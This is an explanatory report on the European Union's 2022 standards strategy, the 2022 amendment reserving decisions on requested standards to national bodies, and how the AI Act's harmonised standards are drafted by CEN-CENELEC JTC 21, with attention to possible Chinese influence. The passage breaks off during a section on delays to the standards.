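# The European Union's standards strategy, the AI Act and China

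## What does the EU's standards strategy say, and what does it say about China?

A technical standard is a document in which specialists agree how to make, test or describe something, such as the size of a sheet of paper or how a phone joins a Wi-Fi network. In the European Union, some standards also have a legal function, because a company that follows them can count on the authorities to treat its product as lawful. The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024, relies on this arrangement. Many European standards start out as international ones, which Chinese experts help to write. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published a strategy on standards in February 2022. Its text is guarded about China, although many commentators took it for a China policy given China's role in international standards.

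### Standards in EU law

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), which governs the system, defines a standard as a voluntary technical specification that a recognised body has adopted for repeated use. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany, adopt national standards. European standards come from three private, non-profit organisations: CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation; CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering; and ETSI, which deals with telecommunications. A harmonised standard is a European standard that one of the three has written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Only these three may write harmonised standards, according to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers* (2022), published with the strategy.

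The regulation also recognises three international bodies: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the IEC for electrical engineering, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency driven mainly by governments. ISO and the IEC have national bodies as members, with one vote per country. DIN therefore sits in both CEN and ISO, while China's national body, SAC, has a seat only at the international level. Under the Vienna and Frankfurt agreements, CEN and CENELEC can adopt ISO and IEC standards, with or without changes, and committees at both levels can vote on the same draft in parallel. *Alignment between European and International standards* (2025) describes these routes and was published by the High-Level Forum on European Standardisation, a Commission advisory group.

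To obtain a harmonised standard, the Commission sends one or more of the three organisations a standardisation request, which sets the content and a deadline. The organisation has a month to say whether it accepts. Its technical committees then draft the standard. The Commission checks the standard against the request and the law and, if it passes, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the gazette of EU law. Authorities then presume that a product which follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. In early 2022 the Official Journal contained more than 3,600 such references.

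The AI Act treats software that ranks job applicants as a high-risk AI system, so it must meet the Act's strictest product requirements, including risk management. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, by the Joint Research Centre, explains that a company selling such software is presumed to meet the risk management requirement if it follows a harmonised standard for it listed in the Official Journal. The company may use its own method instead, but it must then prove that the method meets the Act's requirements, and whoever checks the product must judge unfamiliar evidence. Most firms would rather avoid this. Harmonised standards can therefore come close to being rules, even though private bodies write them and companies need not follow them. Tim Rühlig's *The Rise of Tech Standards Foreign Policy* (2022), a commentary for the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), calls them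 the easiest and often the cheapest way to comply with EU law. The EU's Court of Justice has treated them as part of that law since a 2016 judgment.

### The strategy of February 2022

The European Commission's *An EU Strategy on Standardisation* (2022, COM(2022) 31) is a ten-page policy statement with no legal force of its own. Most of its complaints are about Europe. The strategy says that European standards arrive late, above all in new technologies, while private consortia, many of them led by non-European industry, work faster. Member states, national standards bodies and companies do not pool their resources in international committees. Many of the people who have written standards for decades will soon retire, and there is no formal education to train their successors. The Commission also objects to the distribution of votes in ETSI, where some multinationals hold more votes than the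 bodies that represent all interested parties. On the day it published the strategy, it proposed amending the 2012 regulation to give European national standards bodies the decisive say.

The Commission connects these administrative troubles with economic power. Companies whose solutions become the standard have an advantage over those that must adapt, and the Commission warns that its green and digital policies will fall short if other regions write the standards that go with them. It therefore names six "standardisation urgencies", areas in which Europe needs standards soon if it is to avoid depending on others:

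- the production of COVID-19 vaccines and medicines
- the recycling of critical raw materials
- the clean hydrogen value chain
- low-carbon cement
- the certification of chips for security, authenticity and reliability
- data standards, so that organisations can share and reuse data across Europe

Artificial intelligence is not one of the six priorities. The Commission mentions it in passing, as a subject that will demand new skills from the people who write standards, and in a footnote on the AI Act, then still a proposal. The footnote concerns laws that would let the Commission adopt common specifications, which are its own technical requirements for cases where suitable harmonised standards are missing. The CBI's *European Standardisation Strategy*, a summary from the British employers' federation, has a longer list of priorities that includes "emerging artificial intelligence systems".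 The Commission did take an interest in AI, and in its press release for the launch, *New approach to enable global leadership of EU standards promoting values* (2022), executive vice-president Margrethe Vestager gave data protection in AI as her first example of why standards matter.

Much of the plan concerns new bodies and procedures for coordination. A High-Level Forum would bring together member states, standards organisations, industry, civil society and academics to advise on priorities and help Europeans act together in international bodies. A new Chief Standardisation Officer would steer an "excellence hub" connecting standards experts across the Commission, EU agencies and research partnerships. Among other tasks, the hub would follow international work and supply expertise for common specifications. The Commission also promised a mechanism for itself, the member states and the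 national standards bodies to monitor ISO, the IEC and the ITU, exchange information and agree on a European approach. Smaller measures included help for researchers whose results might feed into a standard and funding for standards projects in Africa.

The strategy emphasises coordination because the members of ISO and the IEC are national bodies. Neither the Commission nor CEN has a vote there, so a common European line depends on DIN and its counterparts choosing to follow it. Rühlig made this point the day after the launch and thought the design clever, since a government would have to accept the shared priorities or draw up its own list. But he was concerned that the Commission offered no significant new money, although European companies were already cutting back their participation in international work for lack of it. He also feared that the hub might grow into an agency that wrote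 common specifications in many areas, which would undermine the private system and move the EU towards the state-led model it was trying to compete with.

### Its wording on China

The Commission does not accuse China of anything in the strategy. It writes in the introduction that "many third countries" take an assertive stance on standards, which gives their industries an edge. In the chapter on global standards-setting, it says that unnamed "other actors" follow "a much more assertive approach" than the EU and have gained influence in international committees. The most pointed passage concerns lithium batteries, facial recognition and the digital twin, a computer model that mirrors a physical object or process. The Commission says that "other world regions are taking the lead" in technical committees in these fields and promoting solutions that often conflict with the EU's values, policies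 and rules, but it attributes even this to Europe's own failure to coordinate. It also says that work on internet protocols has become politicised, without saying by whom.

The strategy mentions China once, later in the same chapter. After discussing cooperation with "like-minded" partners, such as the United States, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, the Commission promises to "continue its dialogue with other countries such as China" and to look for subjects on which the two sides might work together, such as the European Green Deal, the EU's climate programme. This is an offer to talk, although China's place outside the like-minded group may be significant. The press release and the questions and answers do not mention China.

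The strategy does not cite China's strategic approach to standards, although writers often say it does. Others read the strategy as a response to China, some of them before it was published. Table.Media's *European standards* (2022), which appeared on 30 January 2022, was subtitled "how Europe plans to keep China at bay". Bloomberg's *EU Seeks to Counter China's Influence Over Global Standards* (2022) followed two days later. A likely source of the mistake is *Climate protection, AI, competition and China*, a statement by Austria's national standards body, Austrian Standards. The statement quotes the Commission's objective and then says that the strategy "was designed against the backdrop of the stronger involvement of China". It adds that China has followed "a very clear approach for several years" and has raised the number of ISO secretariats it holds from 6 to 71. Neither the approach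 nor the figures are in the Commission's text, but a hurried reader can easily take the passage for a summary of it.

Think tanks also linked the strategy to China. Rühlig described it as Brussels' response to the technology competition between the United States and China. The Brussels trade institute ECIPE (2023) stated without qualification that the EU had published it in response to the risks of China's policy choices and technological strength. *The tech standards that shape the future*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), is more cautious, saying that the strategy "was also a response" to China's growing influence.

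In public, the Commission complained about outsiders in general rather than the Chinese in particular. At the launch, Thierry Breton, then commissioner for the internal market, said that "we are trying to regain control" and that Europe had been open "to all winds" for too long, according to Agence Europe's *Strategic autonomy, European Commission wants to “regain control” of standardisation process* (2022). His example, reported in Bertuzzi's *The risk of fragmentation for international standards* (2022), was ETSI's refusal of a request to include Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, in smartphones. Breton blamed the "undue influence" of non-European companies, while ETSI's director-general replied that the refusal was about scope and timing. American observers felt that the strategy was aimed at them. *How the EU Is Using Technology Standards as a Protectionist Tool* (2022), from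 the ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, argued that the Commission was shutting out American and Japanese experts just when the EU and the United States needed each other against China.

It is still plausible that concern about China helped motivate the Commission. ECFR notes that China is trying to extend its influence over standards for lithium batteries, and in October 2021, four months before the EU strategy was launched, Beijing adopted a strategy to internationalise Chinese standards. The Commission probably had China in mind among its "other actors". But the wording does not show how much China mattered to the Commission compared with American companies and Europe's own slowness, so the commentators are a better source than the strategy for claims about China's approach.

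### What became of the promised bodies

The Commission appointed a Chief Standardisation Officer in June 2022 and set up the Forum in January 2023. It is an expert group with room for 60 members and has 55, according to CEN and CENELEC's *High-Level Forum on Standardization*. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *First meeting of the High-Level Forum picks out strategic standardisation needs* reports that Breton chaired the first meeting, which dealt with clean technology, raw materials, quantum technology and skills. The work then spread over 15 workstreams.

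One of these workstreams dealt with AI, led by CENELEC with Ireland as co-leader. Its plans were modest. The Czech standards office, ÚNMZ, lists a series of web meetings to identify joint activities and plans for carrying them out. In July 2024 the Forum's AI work led to a publication on inclusiveness, which CEN and CENELEC list among its results. Another workstream covered fundamental rights. As part of it, two European consumer organisations, ANEC and BEUC, held a webinar in March 2024 that touched on how much the AI Act leaves to the experts who draft its standards. The webinar was by invitation only, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 3* (2024). The drafting itself happens separately, in JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC.

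The Forum has been about as discreet about China as the strategy. The January 2025 final report of its workstream on alignment between European and international standards opens with "strategic competitors actively trying to influence international standardisation activities" but does not name them. The workstream had planned to study AI as one of its cases, but left it to the AI workstream to avoid duplication and studied only machinery. It could not establish how closely European and international machinery standards match, because nobody systematically collects the dates on which a standard is published internationally, is adopted in Europe and is listed in the Official Journal. Without those dates, it is harder to check the policy's assumption that Europe is losing ground.

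The hub has mostly built a network and shared expertise among the European Commission's services. It monitors international work through an information exchange platform. In slides from 2025, the Commission credited the platform with "early wins", saying that alerts had mobilised member states and led to swift coordination. It named no committee, technology or country, so the claim is hard to assess. The same slides show that the platform was still short of users. A meeting was planned to clarify its purpose, and governments were asked to nominate more experts.

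Outside assessments have been unenthusiastic. ECFR, writing after the Forum had started, found the strategy's proposals for monitoring international standards either inadequate or not yet in place, and criticised the Forum for looking mainly inward and for lacking civil society and foreign policy expertise. The point about civil society seems too harsh, since trade unions, consumer groups and environmental organisations all took part in the alignment workstream, but the other criticisms are harder to dismiss. *Maintaining Europe’s edge*, from the Dutch institute Clingendael, likewise concludes that the EU and its member states still lack a coordinated and strategic approach, despite the attention the strategy brought.

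The Forum has a second mandate for 2026, with seven workstreams. CEN and CENELEC's *The High-Level Forum on Standardization held its fourth meeting* (2026) lists none on AI, but one on global standards-setting and the EU's position. That workstream is to find where European priorities fit with international work and how to promote them. AI does come first among the five priorities in the Commission's 2026 work programme for standards (CEN and CENELEC, 2026). The Commission returned to coordination in its October 2026 proposal for a new Standardisation Regulation. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) quotes Commission executive vice-president Stéphane Séjourné as saying that Europe must not "simply follow standards designed elsewhere".

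## Who may decide on European standards, and do the rules limit Chinese influence?

Since July 2023, only national standards bodies may take formal decisions on European standards requested by the Commission. In ETSI, this takes votes on those decisions away from companies, including Chinese ones. It changes much less in CEN and CENELEC, which write the AI Act's standards, because companies never voted there in their own name. The rule does not apply to drafting, so a Chinese company with a European subsidiary can still help draft standards.

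### Company votes in ETSI

The voting members of CEN and CENELEC are national bodies, and companies have to participate through them. ETSI admits companies directly. ETSI (2022) counted more than 900 member organisations from over 60 countries, including large and small companies, research institutes, universities and public bodies. Members that pay higher fees have more votes, so a multinational can hold more votes than a national standards body.

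The Commission complained of this imbalance in 2022 without naming the multinationals or counting their votes, so its complaint does not measure how strong Chinese companies were in ETSI. ETSI's refusal of the Galileo request does help explain the concern, because companies that vote on whether to accept a request can help block a standard the EU wants before drafting begins.

### The 2022 regulation

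The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a provisional deal on the Commission's amendment in October 2022. The aim was to improve the "governance and integrity" of the system, according to EUbusiness' *EU agrees upgrade for European standardisation system* (2022). The outcome was the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022), a three-page amendment to the 2012 regulation. Where the Commission has requested a standard, only representatives of national standards bodies may now decide:

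- whether to accept or refuse the request
- whether to accept the new work items needed to fulfil it (a work item is a project to write, revise, merge, amend or correct a standard)
- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the standard itself

The Commission may send requests only to an organisation that follows this rule. If ETSI had kept letting companies vote on these matters, it would have received no new requests and so would have had no new harmonised standards to write.

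In the preamble, the legislators welcome the growing cooperation between the European organisations and international stakeholders. They also say that an organisation carrying out a Commission request must take account of the EU's interests, policy objectives and values, and that national bodies are best placed to ensure this. They do not mention China or ETSI. This approach relies heavily on the national bodies, but a body such as DIN forms its position from the views of the companies and other groups on its committees, and some of those companies may have foreign owners.

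Recital 7, in the preamble, deals with national bodies from outside the EU. Some candidate countries, and others that have agreed to align their rules with the EU's, have national bodies that are full members of the European organisations. The legislators did not want to exclude these bodies, so the bodies may still take part in the work. But they cannot block a requested standard that has the support of the national bodies from the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

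The amendment has applied since 9 July 2023 and covers only standards that the Commission requests. ETSI also writes standards for the world market, and the amendment does not change its voting rules for those.

ETSI welcomed the stronger role for national bodies and announced that it was adjusting its rules. Its statement mentioned the acceptance and refusal of requests, but not work items or adoption, which the law also covers. ETSI also insisted that international stakeholders should continue to help prepare standards. The legislators likewise wrote that the change should not affect "the important role played by the broader stakeholder base" in drafting.

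### How CEN and CENELEC applied it

CEN and CENELEC had less to change. Their difficulty was with members outside the EEA, which include the national bodies of the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Turkey. The technical boards, which supervise the two organisations' committees, agreed unanimously on a solution, and CEN-CENELEC (2023) announced that it would cover all decisions launched from 10 July 2023.

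CEN and CENELEC count every vote twice, once for all members and once for the "Blue-type" members, meaning the national bodies of the 27 EU countries, Iceland and Norway. CEN-CENELEC's *Measures to comply with new EU Reg. 2022/2480 amending EU Reg. 1025/2012* (2023), a set of training slides, explains what happens if the two results conflict. The vote can become "pending". The technical committee discusses it within two weeks, and then the matter goes to the technical board. If the board cannot agree, its Blue-type members decide by a weighted vote, which gives larger countries more influence.

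The division of labour otherwise stayed the same. For a joint committee such as JTC 21, the two technical boards decide on requests, new work items, revisions and withdrawals, while the national members vote on whether to adopt a standard. Standards that the Commission has not requested keep their old approval criteria, although according to the slides their voting results will also show the second count.

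CEN and CENELEC also went a little beyond the law. They extended the Blue-type rule to the annexes that link a standard's clauses to legal requirements, and to decisions to remove such links. They gave the technical boards a role in starting a European project when a request relies on joint work with ISO or IEC and nobody begins that work internationally. This last provision may help against foreign influence, since Europe could still develop a standard if ISO or IEC did not act.

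The votes that lost weight in CEN and CENELEC were therefore those of British, Swiss and Turkish bodies. No Chinese organisation had one.

### The route through a national committee

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, and companies take part through national bodies such as Germany's DIN. A Chinese technology company's German subsidiary can join DIN's committee on AI, where it helps to form the German position on each draft. DIN may also appoint an employee of the subsidiary as an expert to one of the JTC 21 working groups, which write the text. American companies can use the same route. The 2022 regulation does not restrict who owns the companies that national bodies draw their experts from.

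A subsidiary in this position has no vote of its own in JTC 21. It has to persuade the rest of the German committee, including competitors, and then the other experts in the working group. But it can propose wording and argue against wording proposed by others, and it learns early what the standard is likely to require.

How much such an expert could influence a standard depends on the checks that follow. Anyone may comment on a draft during the public enquiry, and the national members then vote on it. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said that seven of its officials are registered with JTC 21 as observers. They explain the AI Act to the experts and review drafts, but they do not write the standards or vote on them. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the Act.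 The European Parliament or a member state can still object to a finished standard even after the Commission has approved and listed it.

These checks would probably catch a clause that contradicted the Act. They are weaker on technical choices that the Act leaves open, such as which test method to prescribe. The Commission says it has no power to interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard followed the proper procedure and meets the law's requirements. A company may well have a commercial interest in these technical choices, because it would pay nothing to adopt a method it already uses.

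### Who sits in JTC 21

Nobody has published how many of JTC 21's experts work for Chinese-owned companies, and the Commission does not appear to know. CEN and CENELEC keep the list of experts on an internal platform which, according to the Commission, shows only the national body that appointed each person. An expert appointed by DIN could work for a German carmaker, a Chinese company's subsidiary or a university, and the entry would look the same. Under the code of conduct, participants who pass on what they learn in meetings may not reveal another person's identity or affiliation without consent, unless the official minutes contain the information.

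The best available evidence is a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent out in March 2025, which asked about experts' nationality, gender and the interests they represent. The Commission reports that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. But Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says that a few large companies dominate the work and that Big Tech is overrepresented.

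The two claims conflict less than they seem to. "Independents" may include consultants with corporate clients, which is why the campaigners want consultants to disclose whom they represent. A headcount also doesn't measure how much time each expert can give, and a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting. Without the survey's response rate or the names of the experts' employers, outsiders cannot check either claim. Even full access to the survey would be of little help in assessing Chinese influence, because an expert's nationality does not show who owns the expert's employer.

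The Commission shows that companies are not the only participants. Four organisations with EU funding represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers. Small Business Standards chairs the working group for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important for the Act. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and the trade unions lead the task group on inclusiveness. The environmental coalition ECOS is less active and seems mainly to follow the work. The EU gives the four a total of a little over €4 million a year for all their work on standards, of which AI is a small part.

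### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The inquiry arose from a complaint Corporate Europe Observatory made in July 2025. The group asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the committees' minutes and working documents. It also wanted rules on balanced membership like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

Its legal argument starts from *James Elliott Construction*, the 2016 judgment that treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in giving people access to these standards. The campaigners conclude that the process of making them must also be open.

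The Commission disagrees. It argues that a standard has no legal effect until its reference appears in the Official Journal, so drafts, minutes and experts' contributions are not yet law and the 2024 judgment does not cover them. It argues that releasing them would also harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which own and sell the standards. Members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying this rule to JTC 21 would exclude every company that sells AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge the work requires.

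This last argument is a good one against banning conflicts of interest, but it doesn't justify keeping the experts' employers secret, because a company can take part and disclose that it does. The Commission's only written comment on disclosing the groups' members was that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied at first, and in a letter of 30 April 2026 she asked for a meeting to establish whether the Commission had legal instruments to require more transparency from the standards organisations (Anjinho, 2026). The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that in her decision of 25 November she found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the organisations accountable, had subjected their standards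 to a meaningful review and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged it to use the means it had to make the organisations more open, and made a series of suggestions.

Two days later, the European Ombudsman emphasised those suggestions, which do not bind the Commission, in the announcement *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The dispute was about corporate influence and openness in general, but any serious estimate of Chinese participation would start with the same missing information about who employs the experts.

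### The proposal of October 2026

The rules may soon change again. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reported that the Commission presented its plan for a new Standardisation Regulation on 6 October 2026. At a hearing in March, the Commission official in charge of standards policy had called the revision a core element of the EU's competitiveness programme, according to *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026), a summary by the EESC, the EU's advisory body for employers, workers and civil society.

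Speed is the main concern. The Commission expects to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. EUbusiness lists the means:

- clearer deadlines for the standards that the Commission requests
- clearer rules on common specifications, as a fallback for particular cases
- interim documents that help companies to show conformity while the full standard is still under way
- wider use of technical specifications from outside the European system, under set conditions and safeguards
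- contributions from other standards organisations where the need is urgent or highly specialised

The last two could conflict with the aim of the 2022 amendment, which gave national bodies control over the requested standards. The new proposal would allow more material from other sources, perhaps including the private consortia that worried the Commission in 2022. A specification from such a consortium could reflect Chinese or American choices before a European national body had seen it. Whether this happens will depend on the safeguards.

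EUbusiness' account of the proposal does not mention non-European participants or any limit on their role. It describes stronger duties for European and national organisations to involve small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, and new requirements on transparency and accountability. Depending on their wording, these measures could meet some of the campaigners' requests in the Ombudsman's inquiry. The new regulation would repeal the 2012 one, which sets out the three reserved decisions, so they will stay reserved only if the new law includes them too.

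The Commission also wants stronger EU coordination in international standards bodies, within the rules of the World Trade Organization. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, an analysis for the open-technology association OpenForum Europe, lists a Chief Standardisation Officer and a Centre of Excellence on European Standardisation among the main elements of the revision. These resemble the officer and the hub in the 2022 strategy, but a regulation would give them a firmer legal basis than a policy statement can.

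In response to the 2024 judgment, the Commission would also make standards developed under EU law available free of charge in dedicated repositories. This is awkward for European standards that copy international ones, because ISO and IEC sell their documents. Adach names access to harmonised standards, and its effect on the use of international standards in EU law, as one of the problems that led to the revision.

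OpenForum Europe welcomes the proposal and expects open source communities to benefit. Small businesses are more critical. Their federation SMEunited objected on 8 October, in a statement on EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), that the plan risks reducing small firms' role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation, when standards also help them compete. In Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), dated 3 December, three small-business groups support the objectives but call for stronger representation. Weak representation may also affect foreign influence, because small European firms can seldom spare staff for years of committee work, and the fewer of them take part, the more room there is for large companies from anywhere.

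The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal. Until they adopt it, the 2012 regulation remains in force with its 2022 amendment.

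## How are the AI Act's standards made, and how far do they rest on international work?

The European Commission requests the AI Act's standards, JTC 21 writes them, and the Commission then decides whether to give them legal effect. JTC 21 can adopt an international standard unchanged, and has done so for basic matters such as terminology. For the Act's core requirements, it is mostly writing its own texts. By October 2026, only one of these, on quality management, had completed the process.

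### Articles 40 and 41

Article 40 of the AI Act gives a presumption of conformity to AI systems that meet harmonised standards listed in the Official Journal. The European Commission's 2025 request for standards links this presumption to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which range from risk management to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An authority that doubts such a system has to prove that the system breaks the rules.

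Some manufacturers also need the standards to avoid an outside assessment. Certain product laws, such as the one on toys, let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, still lets manufacturers of products that contain high-risk AI use this option only if they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. One missing standard could therefore force a toymaker to pay for an outside assessment.

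As a fallback, Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications if the standards organisations refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that depart from the request or do not adequately address fundamental rights. The Commission can do this only if the Official Journal lists no standard for the requirement and none is expected within a reasonable period. A company that does not follow the common specifications must show that its own solution is at least as good.

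CEN and CENELEC have missed deadlines, so the European Commission could probably make a case for using Article 41. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said that it had no plans to use the article but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### What the Commission ordered

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request for standards, M/593, with a deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 it replaced M/593 with M/613, which follows the final text of the Act. Sources disagree about the new deadline. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives August 2025. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), slides from JTC 21's Danish secretariat, gives August 2026. The later date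 is more plausible, since the earlier one would have left two months for the work.

The request covers ten subjects, which the European Commission lists in its online FAQ. The table lists them alongside JTC 21's main texts and texts on similar subjects from SC 42, the international AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC. Most of the titles come from Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet that Luxembourg's standards body issued in July 2026. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

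| Subject | JTC 21 text | SC 42 text on a similar subject |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | ISO/IEC 23894 |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284; prEN 18283 on bias | ISO/IEC 5259 series; ISO/IEC TS 12791 on bias |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | ISO/IEC 24970 (draft) |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | ISO/IEC 12792 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | ISO/IEC 42105 (draft) |
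| Accuracy | prEN 18281, for computer vision | ISO/IEC 23282, for language systems (draft) |
| Robustness | none under this name | ISO/IEC 24029 series, for neural networks |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | none in the data sheet |
| Quality management | EN 18286 (published) | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | ISO/IEC 42007 (draft) |

The two committees are thus working on much the same subjects, but this does not show that either has copied the other. JTC 21 also plans a technical report explaining how its standards fit together. The report will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity, according to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*.

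The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Their providers can follow a code of practice instead, but doing so does not give them a presumption of conformity with the Act.

### One standard from draft to Official Journal

EN 18286, on quality management, shows how the process works. JTC 21's working group on operational aspects drafted it. In February 2025 the Commission reviewed it and the other drafts and found problems with their structure, scope and level of technical detail, and with how they fitted together.

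The reviewers used a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the product, not the manufacturer's competence or resources. This last criterion suits a standard for cameras better than one for quality management, which concerns how a company organises its work.

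CEN and CENELEC announced the next step, a public enquiry, in autumn 2025. Normally the national members then hold a formal vote, and the two organisations ratify the text. For the AI Act's standards, however, they had just decided that they could skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. They adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of the month without mentioning how the members had approved it.

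The Commission then took about three months to assess the final text and list it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The listing took effect on 14 October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported that the Commission announced the listing five days later.

It is not entirely clear whether this listing gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which contains the Act's rules on quality management. When the Commission described the presumption in its request, it named Articles 9 to 15. But it has treated a quality management standard as capable of giving a presumption for Article 17, and the 2026 amendment refers to a presumption for the "requirements or obligations" in the part of the Act that contains that article. The presumption was therefore probably meant to cover Article 17.

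### The two routes from SC 42

CEN-CENELEC has mandated JTC 21 both to adopt international standards and to write European ones. Adoption is simpler: CEN and CENELEC take over the ISO or IEC text under the Vienna and Frankfurt agreements and put "EN" before its international number. JTC 21 has done this with SC 42's standard on AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, and its framework for describing machine learning systems, ISO/IEC 23053. iTeh Standards' catalogue for the committee, *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, lists both. Adoption alone does not give a presumption of conformity.

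JTC 21 can also write a European text that refers to an international standard, or borrows definitions and methods from it, and that adds what the Act requires. Such a document has a European number, so readers cannot tell from its title how much of it came from SC 42.

The Commission says that European standardisation relies "preferably" on international work, and Danish Standards, which runs JTC 21's secretariat, calls this the "international first" principle in its slides. JTC 21 has nevertheless departed from this principle for the most important standards. In 2024 it declined to develop two key standards, including one on risk, jointly with ISO and IEC, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). Joint development would have avoided duplicate work, but the text would have needed support from SC 42's worldwide membership, which includes China.

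The public figures do not show exactly how many texts JTC 21 has adopted, adapted or written itself. In July 2026, Portail Qualité counted 18 JTC 21 texts published and 35 in development, compared with 44 and 48 for SC 42. iTeh Standards counts 24 published by JTC 21, perhaps because it treats reports or amendments differently. Neither source breaks its total down by origin.

Still, the Luxembourg data sheet gives some idea of the proportions. It lists five of the 18 published texts, all European projects, so at most 13 can be adoptions of international standards. It also lists 17 of the 35 texts in development, and none of those 17 has an ISO or IEC number. The list is selective and may omit joint projects because they already appear under SC 42, but it includes drafts for most of the ten subjects. International work therefore seems to supply much of the vocabulary and background, while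 JTC 21 writes most of the requirements that companies will use to comply with the Act.

### ISO/IEC 42001 beside EN 18286

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is SC 42's standard for AI management systems, which are the policies and routines an organisation uses to manage its work with AI. The standard requires an organisation to set objectives for its use of AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. The organisation selects the controls it needs from a list of 38 in an annex and gives reasons for leaving any out. Any organisation that develops or uses AI can apply the standard, and an outside auditor can certify that it has done so.

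The European Commission considered whether this standard could serve for Article 17 and decided it could not. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it cited "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the overall objective of the two management systems.

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, and an organisation judges it by criteria it sets in light of its own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose software for ranking job applicants gives women slightly lower scores. Under the international standard, its maker could treat this as a risk to its reputation and decide that the risk was small enough to accept. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts even if nobody notices it or sues.

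ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an organisation to assess how an AI system may affect individuals and society. But it gives the organisation wide freedom to decide how to respond, and does not require that decision to follow the limits in EU law.

The difference in objective follows from this. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation to manage AI responsibly in pursuit of its own aims, whereas Article 17 is meant to ensure that a provider's high-risk systems comply with the Act. It lists 13 elements that a provider's quality management system must contain. They include:

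- a strategy for complying with the regulation, including when a system changes
- tests before, during and after development
- monitoring of the system once it is on the market
- procedures for reporting serious incidents and dealing with authorities

EN 18286 turns these obligations into a system that a company can set up and an auditor can check. According to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, it is mainly for organisations in any sector that put high-risk AI systems on the market. CEN-CENELEC describe it as a framework for governance, documentation and control across a system's life cycle. The consumer organisation ANEC, whose experts helped to write the standard, says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that the standard covers risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity.

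An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives a company no presumption of conformity. The company's routines for internal audits, record-keeping and training are probably useful under either standard, but it would still have to add the legal procedures and reconsider any risk it had judged only by its own interests.

Risk management raises the same problem. SC 42's guidance, ISO/IEC 23894, builds on ISO 31000, a general standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. That effect can be positive, as when an investment does better than expected. Article 9 of the Act instead requires a process to identify and reduce risks to people throughout a system's life. JTC 21 is therefore writing its own standard, prEN 18228.

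### Delays and the acceleration of October 2025

The original timetable was ambitious. In slides from early 2024 (*Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request*), CEN-CENELEC's JTC 21 committee asked how to produce solid harmonised standards in two years "instead of 3-5 years". It also appealed for "people who can write (!)". *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reports that by April 2025, when the first deadline fell, CEN and CENELEC expected to finish in 2026.

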